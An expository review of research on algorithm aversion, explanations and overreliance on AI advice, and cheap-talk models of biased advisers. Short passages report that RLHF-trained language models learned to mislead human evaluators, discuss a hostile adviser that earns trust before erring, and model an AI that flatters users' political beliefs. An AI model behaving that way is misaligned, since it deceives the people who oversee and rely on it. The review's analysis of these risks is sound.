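In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a math test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

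The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5, and 68% for 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles adjusted it by only 1.3 on average.

A third experiment tested whether people would stay with the model after using it and learning how far off the forecasts had been. More than 80% of each group chose to keep using it in some way. People who chose to make limited adjustments missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). People who adjusted it freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5. These people had picked their own methods, which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers had assigned the options on offer at random,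 and participants offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered free adjustment.

In the first experiment, another group saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own. Their forecasts were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. That is roughly equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.56. Only a third of people would hand the whole decision to the model, but people who saw its forecasts moved more than halfway toward them. An all-or-nothing choice can therefore make people seem more averse to algorithms than they would be in ordinary use.

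### The same advice with a different label

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-adviser experiment from the previous section to isolate the effect of the source. Everyone doing the same task received the same advice, the average of many earlier participants' estimates. The researchers told some participants that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

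| What participants estimated | Weight of "human" advice | Weight of "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's chart positions of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The man's weight again, with a student sample | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If the adviser's typical error is half the recipient's, raising the weight on the advice from 0.30 to 0.45 cuts the expected squared error from 2.05 to 1.41. The lowest possible value is 0.80, so the label alone would remove about half of the avoidable error.

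Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 12 points less.

These results contradict the earlier studies less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues measured reactions before people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and at that stage Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depended on whose judgment the algorithm was compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of people bet on the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over themselves. Someone who rejects an algorithm in favor of their own opinion may just be discounting advice, as people do with human advisers.

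People can give too little weight even to an algorithm they appreciate. In another experiment, participants were told that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, when it deserved about 0.5, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when it deserved close to 1. The algorithm's advice therefore got more weight than the person's but fell further short of what it deserved.

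Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts at work. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals were also less accurate than the online participants when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. This accuracy result is less certain than the finding that experts take less advice, because it rests on only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

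### Why people might hold back

Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one. Part of the reason may be surprise, since people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 states perfectly. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

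The 2015 studies offer little support for an older explanation of why people prefer human judgment to a formula. It holds that people want a perfect answer, and think a human might give one but a formula will always make some errors. In the studies, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among people in the larger airline study who rated the model's chances of perfection above their own, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

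Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, reported in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that in uncertain domains people may accept a higher risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. For example, a formula might always miss by 10 points, while an expert is exactly right a quarter of the time and misses by 20 otherwise. The formula has the smaller average error (10 against 15), but only the expert is ever exactly right. Someone who gains nothing from a forecast that is only close should choose the expert, so this preference is a mistake only if moderate accuracy also has value.

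People may also believe that their own case is unique and that an algorithm will treat them as an average. In 2019, Longoni and colleagues proposed this as a reason people resist medical AI. Jackson Lu, a management professor at MIT, gives a similar account in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), which reports that people resist AI more in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Logg and colleagues' dating experiment does not contradict this, because participants were predicting a stranger's tastes and had no reason to feel that the algorithm was overlooking anything about their own case. The belief can be correct, since a patient may know something relevant that the model does not take into account and so have good reason to depart from its advice.

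The wish for control has better behavioral support. Sunstein and Gaffe cite people who navigate for themselves instead of using an app, or who pick their own stocks. The adjustment experiments show that a little control greatly increases use, but the motive does not seem specific to machines. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered people forecasts from either a model or a past participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69% and use of the participant's from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to hand a decision over to anyone, though more were willing to hand it to the model than to the person.

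### What the pooled studies show

Two meta-analyses from 2025 try to reconcile the conflicting results. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations. Here a positive *d* means people favor the AI.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people favor AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment. On average, people favored AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). A randomly chosen person rating the AI would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person rating the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

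The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the results further, after removing eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 (46 samples) | −0.43 (14 samples) |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 (35 samples) | −0.36 (53 samples) |

Much of what the literature calls aversion is in the bottom row, where people prefer the human and have reason to think the human is better. They may be wrong, but the way to change their minds would be to show them evidence of accuracy. The top right cell is the only one where people turn away from an AI that seems more capable, and it has the fewest samples. Results also vary a good deal within each cell. Even in the top left, a new study's result would likely fall anywhere between mild aversion (−0.14) and strong appreciation (0.67).

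Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behavior. This fits the airline study, where people rated the model as more accurate than themselves but often still bet on their own judgment.

The other meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), covers 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people in two decades of consumer experiments and finds mild aversion to AI on average (*d* = −0.21). Aversion has shrunk over time, especially in judgments of performance and competence, and is close to zero in the most recent years. AI itself improved over the same period, so people may have been responding to better advisers rather than losing a prejudice.

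Aversion was also smaller in studies that more closely resembled real life, so some of the measured resistance seems to come from study methods, such as asking people to imagine an AI they never use. The two reviews disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without one.

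### Remedies

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms, and found an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations. That is about as large as the average aversion Zehnle and colleagues report, although the two figures come from different sets of studies. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling users how many other people found the algorithm useful, or presenting the task as more objective.

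Another remedy is to tell people that the algorithm learns, since participants in the 2015 studies thought that humans were better than models at learning from mistakes. In five experiments in *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), with 1,167 participants and real incentives, people used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label.

Greater use of an algorithm is good only if the algorithm is better than the person. A popularity figure or a label does not help anyone tell right advice from wrong, so it is likely to increase acceptance of both. A limit on adjustments instead lets the designer choose how far people may depart from the model. The best limit depends on what those people know. Dietvorst and colleagues note that a tight limit may do harm when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

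### Advisers that can argue

Most of this research is about systems that supply a number or a verdict. The newest article in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis dates from 2022, so it offers little evidence about today's conversational AI. A chatbot can give reasons and answer objections, and its users often never learn whether it was right.

In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, people agreed with a conversational AI more often than with a human adviser. The human advisers argued less accurately, so these experiments, unlike those of Logg and colleagues, do not isolate the effect of labeling the adviser as an algorithm or a person. Errors still seemed to hurt the AI more, since a record of being wrong half the time made it much less persuasive but made no clear difference for the humans. Even with that record, the AI was no less persuasive than the human advisers.

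This reaction depends on people finding out about the mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast. When Jones and colleagues withheld the right answers, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Overreliance therefore looks like a bigger danger than aversion when people ask conversational AI questions whose answers they cannot check.

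People who consider themselves experts may be an exception. In Wolczynski and colleagues' 2026 financial advice experiment, participants who rated their own skill highest accepted far less of the AI's sound advice than everyone else did. The experiment had no human adviser, so these participants may have been resisting advice in general, as the national security professionals did.

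## What explanations do to acceptance

People who hesitate over advice usually ask the adviser to explain it. The explanation can affect acceptance in three ways. It can let the recipient check the advice, as when a mechanic points to the crack in a hose. It can give a feeling of understanding, as when the mechanic describes how a cooling system works without showing whether this hose needs replacing. It can also persuade by being fluent, long or confident. Many explanations do all three, and each effect can increase acceptance, but only checking makes acceptance depend on whether the advice is right.

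### The feeling of understanding

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people with a computer program at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. In one experiment, which Cass Sunstein described in a Valley News column (2016), the researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated 12 jokes, saw four of their partner's ratings, and predicted the other eight. The program, which drew on ratings from 454 people, also started from four ratings and predicted more accurately than the partners did.

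People were still reluctant to rely on the program, partly because they believed that a human's way of recommending jokes was easier to understand. They probably did not understand how humans do it, though. When a wife predicts that her husband will like a joke, probably neither of them could explain how she arrived at her guess.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same false sense of understanding in medicine, in five experiments with 2,699 people. A poster by Cadario (2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the scores. People rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, wrote down the steps, and then rated their understanding again. On a seven-point scale, the rating fell from 5.1 to 4.5 for the doctor and from 4.0 to 3.8 for the algorithm. Trying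 to explain the doctor's method had shown people that they knew less about it than they thought.

The researchers then showed some people a simple diagram of the diagnostic process. The algorithm's diagram showed it comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. People who saw no diagram were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, by 0.57 points in one experiment and 1.08 in another. The gaps shrank to 0.01 and 0.58 among those who saw a diagram.

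A test with Google ads for a skin cancer app gave a similar result. One ad said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and color. The more detailed description raised the share of viewers who clicked from 3.3% to 6.4%.

If the app is accurate, those few words may have led more people to a useful test. But they contain no information about how often the app is right, and the maker of a useless app could have used them too. Similarly, the diagrams removed a poor reason for preferring the doctor but didn't give people a good reason to prefer either.

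### Explanations that make checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the recipient verify the answer. The paper uses a demanding standard for improvement, known as complementary performance, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the recipient must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the recipient can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take a very long search but checking a proposed one is quick.

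An adviser that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the right label for an image, out of 1,000 possible labels, only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people recognize when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time without help would accept the correct labels and work out the rest, reaching an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Someone who is right half the time would reach 55%, compared with 10% for anyone who accepted every label the AI gave.

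Most explanations that researchers have tested do not work like this. They typically show which parts of the input most influenced the AI. Suppose an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review later calls the film terrible, but only someone who reads the whole review will find out. But if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format alone does not determine whether people can check the answer.

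A bad explanation of a correct answer can also lead the recipient to reject the answer, or at best leave them to solve the problem from scratch. Checking an explanation may confirm a right answer but not rule out a wrong one. A drawn route that crosses a wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but there may still be another route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them hardly helps. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would be enough, though the recipient would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

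Fok and Weld tested their idea, that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer, against 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not allow checking, and the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation allowed checking and the pair outperformed both. In the other three, the pair also outperformed both, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The results fit the idea very well, but Fok and Weld already knew them when they judged which explanations allowed checking, so new experiments would be a better test.

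Their argument also implies that an explanation need not describe how the AI reached its answer. A mathematician may guess a theorem by intuition and prove it later, and readers can check the proof even though she did not discover the theorem that way. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that explanations that misrepresent a model's reasoning can give users unjustified confidence. Both points can hold, because the origin of an answer matters little for a decision if the recipient can check the answer. A recipient who cannot check it may use the stated reasoning to judge the adviser, and a false account would then mislead them.

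### When people bother to check

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reports one of the larger tests of explanations. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the answer and confidence of an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people.

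On the beer review task, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When an explanation was added, they were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This happened even though participants learned the right answer after every question and could not earn the bonuses on the review tasks by copying the AI.

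The logic questions show why an explanation can fail to help. The explanations of right answers came from a preparation book, and one of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong answers that were just as short and sounded just as logical. Finding the flaw in one of these arguments took participants much the same reasoning as answering the question.

Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become more careful. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that the people who resisted false arguments were mostly those who already knew the answer.

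Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve, since they could doubt its answer without knowing which one was right.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people that directly varied the effort needed to check an AI's answer. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

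In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and appeared to improve accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they were no better than no explanation. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

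Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple calculation with invented numbers reproduces most of the pattern. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, the AI is right 80% of the time, and anyone who solves the maze gets it right. Solving a small maze takes effort worth 1 point, and solving a large one takes 6. Following a highlighted route takes half a point, and following written directions takes 3. Someone who finds a mistake then solves the maze.

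| Maze | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check, and solve if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, highlighted route | 8 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Large, no explanation | 8 | 4 | – |
| Large, written directions | 8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Large, highlighted route | 8 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Large, no explanation, 50 points for a right answer | 40 | 44 | – |

In the small maze, working out the answer is worthwhile with or without help, so there is little overreliance for the explanation to prevent. In the large maze, accepting the answer unchecked is best unless checking takes very little effort or the reward is high.

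Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *R* for the value of a right answer, and *s* for the cost of solving. Checking beats accepting when its cost is below

(1 − *p*)(*R* − *s*).

For the large maze, this limit is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 points. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.04 points, and even following a highlighted route would not be worth the effort. So people have less reason to check an adviser as it becomes more accurate, which makes them less likely to notice its rare mistakes. Checking less may be sensible when every mistake does about the same harm, but it is dangerous if a hostile adviser can save its errors for the decisions that matter most.

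In one experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues eliminated overreliance by coloring the AI's route blue after it crossed a wall, but only 15 people saw this version. The design also depended on knowing where the AI had gone wrong, and outside the laboratory, a system with that knowledge could correct its mistakes instead of marking them.

### Looking at the evidence

Mazes are unusual because the explanation contains everything needed to check the answer. Most advice rests on evidence that the recipient would have to read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read it. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy that went into building it. Participants could use the verdict or say that it needed more research, and they could open two documents the AI had relied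 on. The AI was wrong on half of the claims.

Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, between 10% and 28% of people followed links to an AI's sources. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, which made them much easier to check. Participants also knew their task was to judge the AI and had up to five minutes for each claim, so they were probably more diligent than people who ask a chatbot a question in passing.

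Explanations partly replaced checking the documents. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict and certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also received a written explanation. But some participants caught mistakes by comparing the explanations with the documents and finding that the AI had misread its own evidence.

Trust in the AI correlated negatively with people's reported use of the evidence (−0.29) and positively with their reported use of its explanations (0.26). Both correlations are weak, and trust accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the use of evidence. Warren and colleagues measured trust at the end of the task, so distrust may have led people to check, or checking may have exposed errors that reduced their trust. If distrust leads people to check, an explanation that makes an adviser seem more trustworthy could make them less likely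 to find the adviser's errors.

Reading the documents was also an incomplete check, because a recipient who can't judge the evidence is only trusting the source instead of the adviser. The researchers removed the sources' names to avoid biasing participants and told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess the sources, and some took statistics as a sign of quality.

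### Persuasion

An adviser can make an answer more convincing without adding evidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve their accuracy.

Training can strengthen this effect. Developers commonly adjust language models by having people rate their answers and rewarding the answers they approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that this training made evaluators more likely to misjudge whether an answer was correct. The models had learned to exploit weaknesses in human judgment and to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

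Wen and colleagues then rewarded models only for being correct, which meant giving the right answer to a question or writing code that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. An adviser can therefore become more accurate without becoming more convincing, or the reverse. This is one reason researchers have also tried training models to give answers that a weaker checker can verify.

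In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations and political opinions do not have correct answers the way a maze does, so this result does not measure how often such systems could talk people into factual mistakes. The experiments by Jones and colleagues address that question more directly. Their AI advisers were only somewhat less persuasive when arguing for a falsehood than when arguing for the truth.

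Advisers seem to change opinions more when they argue their case openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 points, even though people knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This suggests that an explanation the recipient asks for may influence them far more than remarks slipped into other conversations.

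### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Companies and researchers can easily count how often people accept advice, and it is tempting to treat a rise as a success. The earlier formula for selective acceptance shows what can go wrong. Take the same recipient as before (right 60% of the time alone, accepting 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong). Suppose a persuasive explanation raises both figures by 15 points, to 95% and 45%, while a checkable one changes them to 95% and 10%. With independent errors, the results are:

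| Adviser's accuracy | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% accepted, 87% right | 90% accepted, 92% right | 87% accepted, 94% right |
| 60% | 60% accepted, 72% right | 75% accepted, 72% right | 61% accepted, 80% right |
| 40% | 50% accepted, 62% right | 65% accepted, 59% right | 44% accepted, 72% right |

In every row, the persuasive explanation has the highest acceptance, but the checkable one leads to the most accurate decisions. With the worst adviser, the checkable explanation lowers acceptance but raises accuracy by 10 points. A higher acceptance rate therefore does not show that an explanation improved decisions.

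Better decisions do not show it either if the adviser is much more accurate than the recipient. In the top row, persuasion raises accuracy from 87% to 92% only because the adviser is usually right. Fok and Weld make this criticism of several studies in which explanations improved people's decisions but left them less accurate than the AI alone. The explanations may simply have made people trust the AI more.

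Fok and Weld point out that someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and that deferring was still reasonable if the AI turns out to be wrong. Accepting wrong advice once is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment. But comparing how often people accept right and wrong advice over many decisions shows whether an explanation helps them tell the two apart.

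In Warren and colleagues' study, people who received the usual kind of explanation, a justification of the verdict, used the AI's verdict 58% of the time. The figure was 54% for people given no explanation and 52% for people given the AI's reasons for uncertainty. But people given a justification used right verdicts only 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones, about the same as people given no explanation (37) and slightly less than people who read about the uncertainty (39). These differences are small enough to be chance, so the study gives no good reason to prefer the kind of explanation with the highest acceptance.

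## When the adviser may have aims of its own

Persuasive explanations do the most harm when the adviser's aims differ from the recipient's. A financial adviser may know far better than a client how much she should invest, but he earns more commission if she invests more than that. Economists have worked out how much the client can learn from him if she knows about the commission but cannot check what he tells her.

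### What a biased adviser can credibly say

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An adviser knows a fact that the recipient does not, and sends a message that costs nothing and that nobody can check. The recipient then makes a decision that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that an adviser with different interests will in effect report only which of several ranges the fact lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

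*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies a simple version of the model to retail finance. Say a client must decide what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. If she invests a share *a*, her loss is (*a* − *x*)² and the adviser's is (*a* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias. With a bias of 0.05, he would like her to invest 5 percentage points more than is right for her.

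He cannot simply tell her the right number. If she took his number at face value, he would say 45% whenever the right share was 40%. If she expected this and subtracted 5 points, he would say 50%, and so on without end.

He can credibly make vaguer statements, though. Suppose he has only three messages, "a little", "a moderate amount" and "a lot", and she responds by investing 7%, 30% or 73%. When the right share is 40%, he would like her to invest 45%. He truthfully says "a moderate amount", because 30% is closer to what he wants than the 73% she would invest if he said "a lot".

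To find where the ranges must begin and end, take a value of *x* on the boundary between two of them. There the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or he would misreport values close to the boundary. The client responds to each message by investing the midpoint of its range. If the lower range has length *L* and the upper one length *M*, the midpoints lie *L*/2 below the boundary and *M*/2 above it, while the adviser's favorite investment lies *b* above it. The two midpoints are equally far from his favorite when

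*L*/2 + *b* = *M*/2 − *b*, or *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it, or 0.2 longer for a bias of 0.05. Three ranges have lengths *L*, *L* + 0.2 and *L* + 0.4. These add up to 1 if *L* is 0.133, so the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the extra lengths alone, more than the whole scale, so the client can believe at most three different messages.

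Within a range of length *L*, the average squared distance from the midpoint is *L*²/12, and *x* falls in that range with probability *L*. The client's expected loss is then

(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) / 12 = 0.0159.

If she ignored the adviser and always invested half her savings, she would lose 1/12, or 0.0833. If she let him decide, he would always invest 5 percentage points too much, and she would lose 0.05², or 0.0025. So advice removes about 81% of the loss from deciding without it, and delegation removes 97%.

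Three messages is the best case. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in their survey of this literature, *Strategic Information Transmission*, that there is always another stable outcome in which the client ignores everything the adviser says. The adviser then has no reason to say anything informative, so the client is right to ignore him.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, report that people in experiments persistently share more information than the model predicts, so the figure of 0.0159 may be too pessimistic for human advisers. In their own experiment, most of the truthful messages were also the sender's best move, given what the sender expected the other side to do, so a dislike of lying may not be the main reason people share more.

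### Advising and delegating compared

The same calculation works for other biases. The last column of the table gives the client's loss if she delegates but forbids the adviser to invest more than 1 − *b*. Ottaviani, following earlier work by Bengt Holmström, gives this as the best limit she can set.

| Adviser's bias | Messages she can believe | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation | Loss with capped delegation |
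|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The client does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice whenever the adviser can say anything informative. This also holds for biases between 0.25 and 0.29, where nothing the adviser says is credible. Above 0.29 (more exactly, 1/(2√3)), the client does better to ignore him than to delegate without a limit.

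Delegation has the largest proportional advantage when the adviser wants nearly the same thing as the client. With a bias of 0.01, the client loses about 33 times as much by listening and then deciding as by delegating. The adviser also prefers delegation, since he gets exactly what he wants.

However, delegation requires the client to give up the power to change the adviser's choice. Once he announces 45%, she can work out that the right share is 40% and would rather invest that. If she keeps that power, he has no reason to announce 45%, and she is back to three vague messages.

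*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a recipient does better to delegate the decision than to communicate with the adviser, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the recipient's uncertainty. Delegation can therefore become the worse choice when the client has less to learn, even if the adviser's bias is unchanged. Suppose she already knows that the right share lies between 40% and 50%. Investing 45% without advice gives an average squared error of 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, while delegating to an adviser with a bias of 0.05 gives 0.0025.

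Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the recipient worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme, because a veto gives the adviser a new motive to exaggerate. Suppose the client can only accept the adviser's proposal or fall back on investing 50%, and that the right share is 54%. He would like to propose 59%, but she would infer that the right share is 54% and veto the proposal, because 50% is closer. So he proposes 61%, and she accepts because she infers that the right share is 56%. She ends up 7 points too high, when delegating without a veto would have left her 5 points too high. If she learns to expect this, she will trust his proposals less.

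Advising differs from delegating only when the recipient can adjust the decision. When there are only two options and the recipient knows nothing about which is better, following the advice amounts to delegating. A patient deciding whether to have an appendectomy is close to this position, while a minister setting a tax rate can move it up or down from the recommended figure.

Some recipients take advice at face value. Ottaviani models an adviser who cannot tell these clients apart from those who allow for his bias. If his bias is *b* and a share *p* of clients allow for it, he inflates every recommendation by *b*/(1 − *p*). With a bias of 0.05 and half the clients allowing for it, he adds 10 points. The wary clients subtract 10 and learn the truth exactly, while the trusting ones invest 10 points too much and lose 0.01, four times what they would lose if every client were trusting. Warning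 some clients about commissions can therefore harm those who miss the warning.

### When the bias is unknown, large or strategic

The case for delegation assumes that the adviser's bias is modest and known to the recipient. Communication can still work when the bias is unknown. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the recipient is unsure whether the adviser is biased upward. An adviser with no bias can then reveal low values exactly. Similarly, a client might believe advice to buy less because an adviser who profits from sales would be unlikely to give it.

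Delegation is more exposed to this uncertainty because the client's loss from delegating grows with the square of the adviser's bias. Suppose the adviser may be hostile and want to maximize her loss. If she delegates, a hostile adviser invests everything when *x* is below 0.5 and nothing when it is above, and her average loss is 0.583. If he can only advise, and she still responds to the three messages by investing 7%, 30% or 73%, her average loss is at most 0.378. The table shows her expected loss when the adviser, if not hostile, has the same bias of 0.05 as before.

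| Chance that the adviser is hostile | Advice | Delegation | Delegation with a veto on gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| 20% | 0.088 | 0.119 | 0.026 |

Delegation loses its advantage over advice once the chance that the adviser is hostile passes about 6%, and above 14% it is worse than ignoring the adviser. These thresholds are rough because a client who suspected hostility would respond more cautiously to the three messages, and the ordinary adviser would then change what he says.

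The last column assumes that she can recognize any proposal more than 30 points from the right share and invests 50% instead. The ordinary adviser is never that far off, so the veto doesn't change her loss with him. It cuts her loss with the hostile adviser from 0.583 to 0.119. Recognizing gross errors would also help her with ordinary advice, but delegation with the veto would still do better in every row.

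A veto can also deter bad proposals. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which a veto beats delegation however far apart the two parties' preferences are, within the feasible range. This holds if the veto leads the adviser to drop poor projects he would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are common enough. The result is compatible with Dessein's because a veto is a nuisance when the adviser is slightly biased and every proposal is reasonable, but valuable when some proposals are very bad and the recipient has some chance of recognizing them.

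That last condition may not hold when the adviser is strategic. If the client could recognize only proposals more than 80 points off, the hostile adviser could do nearly as much damage as he could without the veto. The model also covers only one decision, so it leaves out the trust that a hostile adviser can first earn on low-stakes decisions.

### An adviser that wants to please

An adviser's bias can also depend on who is asking. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that has more information than the user about a politically charged fact. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, which gives it a reason to tilt its answer toward what the user would like to believe.

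Some users understand this incentive and allow for the bias. They still learn less than they would from an adviser that aimed only for accuracy, because the AI's answers vary less with the facts. Similarly, in the investment example, a client who knew the bias exactly could still get only three messages from her adviser. Users who underestimate the incentive mistake the flattery for information. Their factual beliefs shift toward their political preferences, and the beliefs of people on opposite sides move further apart.

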